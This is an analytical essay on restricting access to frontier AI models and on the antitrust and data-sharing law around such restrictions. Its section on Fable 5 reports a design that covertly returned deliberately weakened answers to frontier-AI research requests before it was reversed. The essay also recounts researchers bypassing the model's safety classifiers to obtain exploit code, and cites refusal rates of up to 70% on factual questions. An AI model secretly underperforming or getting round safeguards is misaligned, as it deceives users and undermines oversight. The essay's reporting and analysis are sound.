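Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They have the same weights, but Anthropic sold Fable to the public and offered Mythos only through Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. Glasswing began in April with Mythos Preview and later grew to several hundred organisations worldwide, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5*.

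The two versions differ in their safeguards. Fable runs alongside classifiers, separate AI systems that detect restricted subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of frontier AI models. When a classifier detects one of these in Anthropic's apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

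The cybersecurity limit addresses misuse, and it has to be broad because a defender's request can look just like a criminal's. The limit affects competition between security firms, though it doesn't stop other AI developers from training models. A firm inside Glasswing can search its clients' software with Mythos, while a competitor outside has only Fable, which made no progress on offensive tasks in Anthropic's tests with the classifiers on.

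A narrower rule would admit any security firm that proved its identity and had permission to test the systems it worked on. Anthropic moved towards this in November, when it let organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research apply for access to the next version, Mythos 5.2. Narrowing the classifiers is harder. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company blocks many requests that are probably harmless so that anyone who finds a small gap in the classifiers is more likely to reach something harmless than something dangerous.

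The biology limit also addresses misuse, but it is broader. Earlier Claude models blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, whereas Fable passes most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that Mythos 5 can't yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. But it calls this judgement much less clear than for earlier models, and says the model could probably speed up a well-funded team of experts. The same skills have peaceful uses. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy.

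This limit could favour Anthropic over some of its own customers. Anthropic says its protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, and that it is investigating promising candidates for nine of 14 targets. A biotechnology company that bought Fable would mostly get Opus's help with the same work. Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose the limit for this reason, and the danger is serious enough to justify some restriction. Anthropic planned to remove the biology safeguards, but not the cyber ones, for vetted researchers, so that they would get only the abilities they needed. It intended to start with a small number of researchers, so drug companies have good reason to want quick and impartial admission.

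### The limit on AI research

At first, Fable would give deliberately weakened answers to requests for help with frontier AI development, without telling users. Willison (2026) quoted the original wording of the system card, which Anthropic has since revised. Anthropic could weaken the answers by altering the user's prompt or by steering the model's internal computations. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the passage in which Anthropic said it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

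Researchers objected within hours. The next day Anthropic apologised, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). It then changed the system so that flagged requests visibly went to Opus 4.8.

Hiding the limit could do additional harm. A developer who gets a refusal can turn to another supplier, but one who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may abandon a good idea or build on bad code. An outside tester might also underrate the model. Secrecy presumably made the limit harder to evade, because users couldn't see which requests had triggered it. Making the limit visible solved the trust problem but left the restriction in place.

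In the revised system card, Anthropic explains the restriction by saying it worries about speeding up AI development in general and about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It admits it is uncertain how severe these risks are. The classifiers target work such as designing AI chips and building the software that trains large models, and Anthropic says the vast majority of AI research falls outside them. Vetting customers for criminal intent wouldn't prevent the harm Anthropic describes, because well-meaning developers could cause it.

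Andrew Ng, who formerly led Google Brain, accepts the limits on hacking and biological weapons but rejects this one. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* (2026), he argues that Anthropic used safety as an argument to hinder potential competitors. He asks readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding people to write competing software with its tools, or Google forbidding searches that might help someone build another search engine. He adds that Anthropic has benefited from open research, including the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published freely.

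Anthropic calls these limits "competitive use safeguards" in one of the system card's headings, which gives Ng some support. But the phrase may describe only the uses that Anthropic restricted, not its motive for restricting them.

Mowshowitz replies to such criticism that Anthropic has fully legitimate reasons to keep others from developing frontier models with Fable, even if some of those reasons are competitive. This is a good reply, because a mixed motive doesn't make a risk less real. A company that sincerely believes frontier models are dangerous has little reason to sell competitors its best tool for building them. Ng's examples also involve companies with much more market power than Anthropic. A developer whom Anthropic refused in June could use Opus 4.8, buy from OpenAI or Google, or download an open-weight model. Such restrictions are common in the industry. OpenAI has accused xAI,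 the developer of Grok, of breaking OpenAI's terms, and says xAI's own terms are similar.

But this doesn't answer the objection Goldman quotes from Jeremy Howard, the head of the research group Fast AI, that Anthropic lets itself use its best model for frontier research while holding others back, so the frontier still advances and the imbalance of power grows. That is a serious problem for Anthropic's first reason. If the aim is to slow AI development in general, the limit should also apply to Anthropic's own researchers, who used Mythos 5 extensively before its release.

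Anthropic's second reason still holds, because a company can consistently believe that it is more careful than its rivals. But the rule Anthropic adopted treats careful and reckless competitors alike. The reason instead supports a rule that distinguishes between them, such as giving full help to any developer that meets a published standard for testing, security and safeguards.

The stakes were probably modest in June. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had not produced a sustained doubling in the speed of its own AI progress, and it judged the model well below its human engineers. A competitor without full access therefore lost less than the critics feared, but Anthropic also prevented less danger than its argument implies. Both the loss to competitors and the danger prevented would grow with more capable models. The small share of traffic affected does little to show that competition is safe,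 because so few organisations train frontier models that a limit on all of them could still affect only a tiny part of Anthropic's business.

### OpenAI's notice to Cursor

Cursor is a code editor whose users can choose among models from several companies. SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later OpenAI said it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and wouldn't provide its forthcoming Astra model at all. OpenAI had a limited time to cancel its contract after a change of owner, and it gave the longest notice allowed.

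OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. As examples, it says that Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI adds that it uses custom contracts with large partners partly to ensure "safety at scale", and that it becomes more accountable for how partners use its models as the models become more capable.

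Broken contracts and unsafe use are different problems. A competitor that trains its models on OpenAI's outputs may cost OpenAI money without harming anyone else. Safety is at risk if the competitor copies dangerous abilities into a model with weaker protections, or if a partner fails to watch for misuse. OpenAI's notice gives evidence of broken agreements but describes no unsafe use of its models in Cursor.

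The cutoff would also have been incomplete. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by entering their own API keys and paying standard prices. OpenAI would then have dealt with each developer directly and could have closed individual accounts. But the models' answers would still have appeared in SpaceX's product, so the cutoff would have been a weak defence if the worry was that SpaceX might copy the models.

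Cursor said that OpenAI's models accounted for about 5% of its users' traffic. It already offered Grok 4.5, and Anthropic said within hours of the notice that it would add computing capacity for Claude in Cursor (Shah and Kalia, *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*). The cutoff would therefore probably not have put Cursor out of business. But the 5% figure may understate the damage, because it covers only the models that Cursor already had, and programmers who wanted Astra might have left for another tool. OpenAI sells its own, Codex, and IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the withdrawal would strengthen it.

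The cutoff never happened, because OpenAI extended the deadline on 12 November and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. SpaceX had just renamed the editor Grok Build, and the editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI says the agreement strengthens protections on the use of its models and their outputs, and credits technical progress by both companies' teams. So by December, OpenAI considered a narrower remedy than complete refusal good enough. The threat of a cutoff may have helped it get those protections.

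### When refusing a rival is unlawful

In both the United States and the European Union, a company can normally choose its customers and refuse to sell to a competitor. The main exceptions apply to companies with great market power. Different rules apply when several companies agree to refuse a customer.

American law rarely requires one company to supply another. Section 2 of the Sherman Act prohibits companies from gaining or keeping a monopoly by improperly excluding competitors, so a claim fails if the company has no monopoly and no real prospect of one. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a company that owned three of the four ski mountains in Aspen. For years the company had sold a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, but it ended the arrangement and wouldn't sell the rival its lift tickets even at full price. It gave up profitable sales without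 a convincing business reason.

In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court described *Aspen Skiing* as at or near the outer limit of antitrust liability. It warned that forcing companies to share can discourage investment, and that judges are poorly suited to set the terms.

European law goes somewhat further. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from abusing a dominant position, which courts generally presume at a market share of 50% or more. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper was refused access to a larger competitor's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice said the refusal would be unlawful only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the smaller newspaper, it had no objective justification, and the network was indispensable. The Court pointed out that newspapers could also reach readers by post or through shops.

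The Court applied an easier test in its *Android Auto* ruling of February 2025. Google had kept an electric-car charging app off its in-car system. Because Google had developed the system for other companies' apps as well as its own, the app's maker didn't have to prove that access was indispensable. Google could still justify a refusal if access would endanger the system's security or integrity, or if providing access was technically impossible. A dominant company that sells its model through an API might face the same test, since it has also built something for others to use. A safety argument could then succeed, but only if the company supported it with evidence.

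OpenAI's notice to Cursor somewhat resembles *Aspen Skiing*, because it would have ended a nearly four-year relationship with a company that now belonged to a rival. But OpenAI had a business reason, the broken contracts, and was willing to let Cursor's users buy access at standard prices. In Europe, *United Brands* (1978) limits a dominant supplier's freedom to cut off a long-standing customer that follows normal commercial practice. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to explain why it held the conduct of Musk's other companies against Cursor.

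Both arguments would first require proof that OpenAI has market power. The 5% figure measures Cursor's dependence on OpenAI, not OpenAI's share of a market, so it doesn't settle that question, though it does suggest that Cursor could have managed without OpenAI. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that European rules on switching between cloud providers would not have helped Cursor, because they protect customers who leave a provider, not those whom a provider drops.

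A case against Anthropic would be harder still, because monopoly power usually has to last. A competitor might argue that Anthropic was the only seller in a separate market for Mythos-class models in June, but by September Anthropic's own tests showed that GLM-5.3 was close to Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks. On the known facts, both companies' decisions were probably lawful. That is little evidence that their safety reasons were good, since a company without market power can lawfully refuse a competitor for a bad reason or no reason.

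### The export restriction of June 2026

A government can also cut off customers for reasons unrelated to competition or the release of weights. The American order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline on 12 June followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit the flaw. The order's restriction on foreign users applied even to Anthropic's employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

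Anthropic considered the order disproportionate. It says weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws and could produce the same code. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the fault, though it reports that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

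The public got Fable back on 1 July, but foreign organisations waited longer for Mythos. The US government approved access to Mythos for some American organisations on 26 June. Four days later, Anthropic was still working with officials to restore it to other Glasswing partners, American and foreign. A European bank or public agency that wanted Mythos therefore needed consent from both Anthropic and the US government. Ng wrote that the shutdown led many governments, including American allies, to discuss how to secure AI that nobody else could switch off. Restricting a hosted model can therefore increase demand for open-weight models.

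### Who should decide on admission

Anthropic chose Glasswing's members in consultation with the US government, and each has different weaknesses in deciding who gets access. A developer knows its model best, but can profit by excluding a competitor. A government usually has no competing model to sell, but it may favour its own country's companies and cite national security instead of giving reasons. Anthropic met the last problem on 12 June, when the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but called for a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", which its own customers could reasonably ask of Anthropic too.

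Published criteria would make it easier to tell a safety decision from a commercial one, provided they were based on potential harm. A company that wants cyber abilities should have to show who it is, whose systems it will test and how it protects its accounts. A biology laboratory should have to explain its purpose and precautions, and an AI developer should have to describe the safeguards on the model it is building. Under these criteria, competing with the provider would not be a reason for refusal. A provider could still turn away a competitor that had broken its terms, but it should identify the breach and say what would restore trust.

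Conditions of use can also deter competitors without naming them. Anthropic keeps all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days to detect attacks. It promises not to train models on this data or use it for anything unrelated to safety. A rival may still not want Anthropic to hold its unreleased code, so independent checks on that promise would make the condition fairer.

Admission criteria should also consider what applicants can get elsewhere. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. One of its four measures is how far a jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools, and that measure would work for admission too. Withholding an ability in April may prevent many attacks, but it prevents fewer once a similar model is free to download. Anthropic would therefore need to review its limits whenever a model like GLM-5.3 appeared.

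The developer could make the first decision, since it can act quickly and understands the model. Applicants should then be able to appeal to a body that doesn't sell models and has enough access to check the claimed danger, much as government institutes already test models before release. In an emergency, the developer could cut off a customer first and explain afterwards. It could keep the details of its classifiers secret to avoid helping people evade them, but it would have to tell customers when a limit applied so that they could appeal. Appeals would also have to be fast. If leads over open-weight models last three to five months, a company that wins its case after six may no longer need the model.

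## The Google search ruling and access to data

Antitrust law rarely requires one company to supply another, but a court has more freedom to order this once it has found that a company broke the law. In August 2024 a federal court in Washington ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements that appear with search results. Google had paid companies such as Apple, Samsung and Mozilla under exclusive agreements that made it the default search engine on their products. In September 2025 the judge, Amit Mehta, ordered Google to share some of its data with competitors, but declined to make it sell its Chrome browser or to ban the payments altogether.

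According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the exclusive agreements brought Google far more queries than any rival received. Google used those queries to improve its results, which attracted more users and therefore more queries. An antitrust remedy should take away what a company gained by breaking the law, and the court counted this advantage in scale among Google's gains.

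### What Google must share

The court's *Final Judgment* (5 December 2025) covers two sets of data. One describes Google's index, its database of web pages. For each page, Google must supply an identifying number, the address, a note of any duplicates, when it first saw and last visited the page, a spam score and a flag for the type of device. A rival can use this to decide which pages are worth collecting, but it still has to fetch them and work out how to rank them.

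The other set comes from Google's users. Google must share the data behind GLUE, a statistical record of what people searched for, what they saw and how they responded, and behind RankEmbed, a machine-learning model that helps match queries to pages by meaning. It doesn't have to share its algorithms, ranking signals or finished language models. The court also excluded advertising data because the plaintiffs (the Justice Department and a large group of states) had not shown that sharing it would increase competition.

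Google has to provide the user data at least twice. The court will set the final number, based partly on how useful the data still is after privacy treatment. Google can charge only its marginal cost, the extra cost of supplying one more recipient. It must also sell competitors its live search results, for up to 40% of their American queries in the first year and a shrinking share over five years. The court meant this as temporary help while competitors improve their own search engines.

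### Who qualifies, and how the court treated chatbots

Only a "Qualified Competitor" can receive the data. The plaintiffs decide who qualifies, with advice from a Technical Committee of five independent experts. A company must meet data security standards, accept regular audits, pose no risk to American national security, and show that it plans to invest and compete in search or search advertising. It must also requalify every year. The plaintiffs called the yearly requirement unnecessary red tape, but the District Court sided with Google because an audit might not happen until after someone has misused the data. The court expected Microsoft, DuckDuckGo and OpenAI to requalify without difficulty.

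OpenAI can qualify because the court treated AI chatbots as competitors to search engines. Google objected that chatbots were outside the markets it had monopolised. The court replied that chatbots connected to a search engine meet many of the same needs, and that Google might otherwise make similar exclusive deals for Gemini, its own chatbot. But the court rejected the plaintiffs' definition, which would have covered any product using generative AI, including features of Gmail and Google Photos. The final definition covers products whose main functions include answering questions on a wide range of topics, so a company that makes only an image generator would not qualify.

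Recipients can use the data only to serve users through a search engine, search advertisements or a chatbot of this kind. They can't sell it or pass it on unless the committee or the court agrees. The court reads "serving users" to include improving algorithms and products, and the licence terms in the judgment don't expressly forbid training a language model on the data.

Google can't share any user data until the plaintiffs, in consultation with the committee, have chosen privacy and security safeguards. Google then has up to six months to build them. The committee gets deeper access than any competitor, since it can read Google's source code and interview its staff. But committee members have to keep what they learn confidential and can't speak publicly about their work.

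### Appeals and enforcement

The judgment took effect in early February 2026 and lasts six years, but both sides have appealed. The plaintiffs want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and overturn the decision to let Google keep paying Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports that Google argues it merely competed on the merits. If Google wins on that point, the duty to share data loses its legal basis. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

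Google and the enforcers are also still arguing in the trial court about how to carry out the judgment. By late October Google had complained there that the enforcers' proposed measures went beyond what the court intended, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

### The European duty to share search data

In the European Union, Google has to share search data even though no court has found that it broke the law by withholding it. The Digital Markets Act places duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers. Article 6(11) requires a gatekeeper with a search engine to give competing search engines anonymised data on queries, rankings, clicks and views.

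Google has had to comply since March 2024, but its first offer attracted almost nobody. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) describes a quarterly dataset that was on average four and a half months old. It included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months, which removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries. Google also excluded AI chatbots.

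On 16 July 2026 the European Commission adopted a binding decision on what Google must do. The table compares the decision with the American judgment, using details from the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Why Google must share | It broke antitrust law | It is a gatekeeper |
| User data | Data behind GLUE and RankEmbed | Queries, results, rankings, views and clicks |
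| AI chatbots | Eligible if the company plans to compete in or with search | Eligible if they offer online search |
| Training general-purpose AI models | Not expressly forbidden | Forbidden |
| Minimum size of recipient | None fixed | 50,000 monthly users in the EU, and either two years of service there or, for newer firms, over €50 million in investment |
| Supply | At least twice | Continuous, with a delay of at least seven days, for up to five years per recipient |
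| Price | Marginal cost | Cost of sharing plus a limited return |
| Start | Once safeguards are working | January 2027 |

The dispute over unique queries matters because a small search engine learns least about rare searches. Suppose a rival has one-fiftieth of Google's traffic. If Google receives a query a million times a year, the rival receives it about 20,000 times, which is plenty to learn from, but it receives a query that Google sees 20 times a year only about once every two and a half years. The rival needs Google's data mostly for rare queries like this one, which Google's rule would have removed.

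The Commission's method filters out searches with rare words rather than rare queries. Google must drop searches that contain a word used by fewer than 50 people, according to PPC Land's *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals*. The search "bakery with parking near the old harbour" contains only common words, so it can stay in the dataset even if almost nobody else has typed it.

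### The privacy objection

Search records can identify people even without their names. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Reporters at the *New York Times* soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches, which were all listed under the same number and together described her life.

Under the Commission's method, Google must remove usernames, internet addresses and exact times, so that recipients can't readily tell which searches came from the same person. It must also ensure that each user has the same location, device type and language as at least 999 others in the data, and 95% of users will be in groups of at least 29,000. Recipients must keep this data separate from their other data and must not try to identify anyone. Independent auditors check recipients before they receive any data,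 again within six months of the start, and every year after that.

Google considers this inadequate. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that Europeans' searches "would be exposed to unfamiliar companies" without proper anonymisation or consent, according to AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026). The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google challenged the decision in court at the end of September and asked for it to be suspended.

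The privacy risk is real, although Google benefits from keeping the data and its own privacy method made the data nearly useless to competitors. The American court, which had no such interest, concluded that user data would probably still contain highly sensitive information even with suitable safeguards. The Commission describes the remaining risk under its own method as insignificant. It may be right about the average record, but a search made of common words can still reveal who typed it. For example, a colleague might guess who searched for "school nurse divorce custody".

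More recipients also mean more places the data could leak from. Suppose ten companies hold it and each has a 2% chance of a serious leak in any year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak over five years is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. These numbers are invented, and a leak of altered records would do less damage than a leak of Google's originals. The Commission's reviews of its measures, due every two years, can protect data shared later but can't recover data that has already leaked.

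The complaint about consent is weaker under European law, because properly anonymised data no longer counts as personal. But the anonymisation covers only the people who typed the searches. If someone searches for the footballer Kylian Mbappé, the dataset still names Mbappé. The Commission accepts that recipients therefore remain subject to the EU's data protection law.

On balance, the objection justifies strict conditions and a limited number of recipients, but not Google's original threshold. Before January, a careful regulator would also pay outside experts to try to identify people in a test sample, because a failed attempt would be better evidence than either side's assurances.

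### Would stronger rivals make AI safer?

People who see concentrated power as a danger could argue that both orders would make AI safer, though that is not a stated aim of either. They could argue that data would improve competitors' search products, people would switch to them, and Google would have less control over what people read and which AI systems they use.

Better data helps a competitor only if people try its product. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect* criticises the American remedies for still letting Google pay tens of billions of dollars a year to be the default on nearly every phone. The court had feared that a ban would hurt small browser companies and raise phone prices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*. Sharma (2026) argues in *Search Remedies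 in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* that the remedies can succeed even if Google remains the market leader. That is plausible for competition, because a credible challenger can push the leader to improve without overtaking it. But such a challenger would do less to reduce Google's power over what people see.

OpenAI already competes with Google at the frontier of AI, so giving it search data would divide power more evenly between two large companies. It would not help a university spin-off with 5,000 users, which couldn't meet the European minimum. The European ban on training general-purpose models also limits how far the data can strengthen anyone's AI outside search. This weakens the argument about concentrated power, but it also means the data should do little to speed up a race at the frontier.

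Access to search data also has a more direct benefit. Many chatbots look up web pages before they answer, and search data can help them find relevant and recent ones. Someone who asks about a drug interaction may then get a more accurate answer, even if no customers leave Google. But accuracy is only part of safety, because better search results may also help someone who is planning to poison another person.

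Neither arrangement tests for that. The auditors check how a company protects the data, not how its chatbot behaves, so a company could pass every audit and still release a dangerous model. If OpenAI's share of searches rises after January, that will be some evidence that the data helped it compete. Researchers would have to measure safety separately, for example by comparing how often chatbots give harmful answers before and after they receive the data.

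### Researchers' access to platform data

A different European law, the Digital Services Act, gives researchers access to some of Google's data. Article 40 lets them study the risks that very large platforms and search engines, including Google Search, create for society, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to children. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which for Google is ultimately Ireland's. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and promise to publish their results free of charge. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets.

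The detailed rules for this procedure took effect in October 2025. The law also gives researchers a simpler way to get data that is already public on a platform. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data.

To find out whether Google leads teenagers from diet tips to pages that promote anorexia, a researcher would need to follow the same people's searches over time. The data prepared for competitors doesn't allow this, because Google has to break the links between each person's searches. Under Article 40, the researcher could ask to study linked searches in a secure facility. DuckDuckGo could not use Article 40 to improve its search engine, because it has a commercial interest.

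The two laws can therefore succeed or fail separately. New search engines could succeed using Google's data even if nobody learns whether search results harm teenagers. A study could prove such harm without Google losing any customers, and it would reveal what Google used to train Gemini only if that was relevant to the risk the regulator had approved for study.

### Published training data

If a developer publishes an AI model's training data, anyone can check where the model's abilities and faults may have come from. The strongest example is LAION-5B, a list of nearly six billion links to captioned online images, which the German non-profit LAION published in 2022. Stability AI, then a young company, and its research partners used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion. The open dataset thus helped newcomers compete with large companies that had private image collections.

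It also contained links to images of child sexual abuse, as David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in December 2023 in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. Thiel could not lawfully collect and look through such images, so he used LAION's own scores for explicit content to pick out suspicious links. He then relied on PhotoDNA, a service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and on child protection organisations to check them. Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside checks confirmed more than 1,000. The true number was probably higher, since many links had stopped working and fingerprints mostly catch images that the authorities already know.

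The investigation was possible because the list was public. Outsiders could not have run the same check on the private data used to train a closed image generator, so the finding is not evidence that closed datasets were cleaner. A short public description of the data, such as the summary that the EU's AI Act requires, would not have revealed individual links.

However, the discovery came only after LAION-5B had been public for about 20 months. Developers had used it successfully throughout that time, which showed that the data was good enough to train image generators but did not reveal what else it contained.

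By then, withdrawing the dataset could not undo the harm. LAION took it offline within days and published a cleaned version in August 2024, with 2,236 links removed. But people who had downloaded the original list could keep it, and some could use it to find the images. Developers had already trained models on the data. Thiel recommended that websites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had added safeguards, but no one could withdraw private copies.

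LAION could have run the fingerprint check before publishing anything. A developer with a closed dataset can do the same, and can let an outside auditor confirm the result without giving the public a list of links. This would catch many known abuse images with much less risk of spreading them. It would be less useful to an artist or a patient who suspects that a model was trained on their work or medical photographs, because they would have to rely on the auditor to search the dataset.

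## Antitrust law and safety cooperation between AI companies

Antitrust law forced Google to share data with its competitors in the search case, and AI companies complain that the same law discourages them from cooperating on safety. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive urged companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He also asked the US government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI replied the same day that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

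AI companies that "collaborate on safety" might tell each other about dangerous faults, test each other's unreleased models, or agree to stop training new ones. The first two give a competitor information or evaluation access, but they don't stop anyone from selling anything. An agreement to stop training limits competition itself, so it carries a far greater legal risk.

### What antitrust law forbids

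Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against benefits such as a better product. This can take years. But a few kinds of agreement are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering the companies' reasons. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers and, usually, limit output.

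A company that pauses training on its own doesn't violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which applies only to agreements. If companies do violate it, private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. State attorneys general can also sue, even if federal officials have no objection.

The main precedent on safety is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to bid against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would produce careless designs and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", reasoning that Congress had decided that competition serves the public and that an industry could not argue that it was an exception.

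Under the decision, companies can still argue that an agreement gives customers safer and therefore better products, but not that they must stop competing because competition makes them careless. AI companies that wanted a joint pause because rivalry left too little time for testing would be making almost the same argument as the engineers.

In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), the lawyer Nicholas Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on outsiders, but doesn't advise companies to count on it. The difference from engineering is mainly one of scale, since a badly designed bridge also kills people who had no part in hiring the engineer.

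### Sharing findings about faults

If Anthropic found a way of wording requests that defeats the safeguards of both Claude and GPT-6, and explained it to OpenAI, both companies could fix the fault and go on competing for the same customers. A court would weigh this exchange under the rule of reason, and it would probably pass easily. The exchange would be riskier if Anthropic's engineers also mentioned launch dates or prices, because competitors can use such details to avoid undercutting each other.

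Some companies already share findings. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), the public knows very little about how the agreement works.

The forum's members have been more hesitant about distillation. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that they took "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify it, and had not discussed how to counter it. Their caution about countermeasures is easier to understand. If OpenAI tells Anthropic which accounts look suspicious, it is sharing information, but if the two agree not to serve those accounts, they are jointly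 refusing customers. Courts can treat that much more severely than one company's decision to drop a customer.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o3, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards for the other, and both published their findings. On one set of factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often but made more mistakes.

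The companies tested only models that were already public. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests they may have feared that going further would attract regulators' attention. That is possible, but they also had a commercial reason not to show a competitor their next product.

Testing unreleased models would be more useful, because the developer could fix faults before release. But it would also show each company how good its competitor's next model was and roughly when to expect it. A company that learned it was six months ahead might delay its launch or keep its prices high. A court would therefore scrutinize this exchange more closely than a report of a single fault, but would probably still apply the rule of reason.

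Companies can reduce the antitrust risk of testing each other's models by using testers who don't work on products and who report only faults. They can also give a non-competitor access instead. The UK AI Security Institute doesn't sell models, so its testing of GPT-6.2 Astra before launch didn't raise this problem. But a competitor that has trained similar systems and seen how they go wrong might find faults that the institute would miss.

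### Agreeing to stop training

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett describe how a joint pause might work. Developers would test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models. The developers would then investigate and reduce the danger, and resume work once the models met agreed safety standards.

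Felstead finds that the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit to a pause. If each decides for itself whether to pause, they have made no agreement. If they all sign a contract to pause, a court may treat the contract as a plain limit on output and condemn it without considering safety. Their legal risk would be somewhat lower if each signed a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. But one company's failed test would still halt another company's work. Notices, inspections and penalties make companies more likely to keep to a pause, but they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

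Companies want a binding agreement because pausing alone can be expensive. In the invented example below, two developers have similar models ready, and each can release now or test for two more months. The numbers are gains and losses in millions of dollars, compared with both releasing now. Each developer's extra testing costs it 50 and saves both developers 50 each in expected losses from accidents, which damage the whole industry's reputation. If only one developer tests, the other takes 200 in sales from it.

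| | B tests | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A +50, B +50 | A −200, B +250 |
| A releases | A +250, B −200 | A 0, B 0 |

Each company earns more by releasing now, whatever the other does, so both release, although both would be better off if both tested. Price cartels have the same structure. Each company is tempted to cut its price, and an agreement to keep prices high leaves both better off, but at their customers' expense. A judge therefore can't tell a safety agreement from a cartel by the companies' incentives alone.

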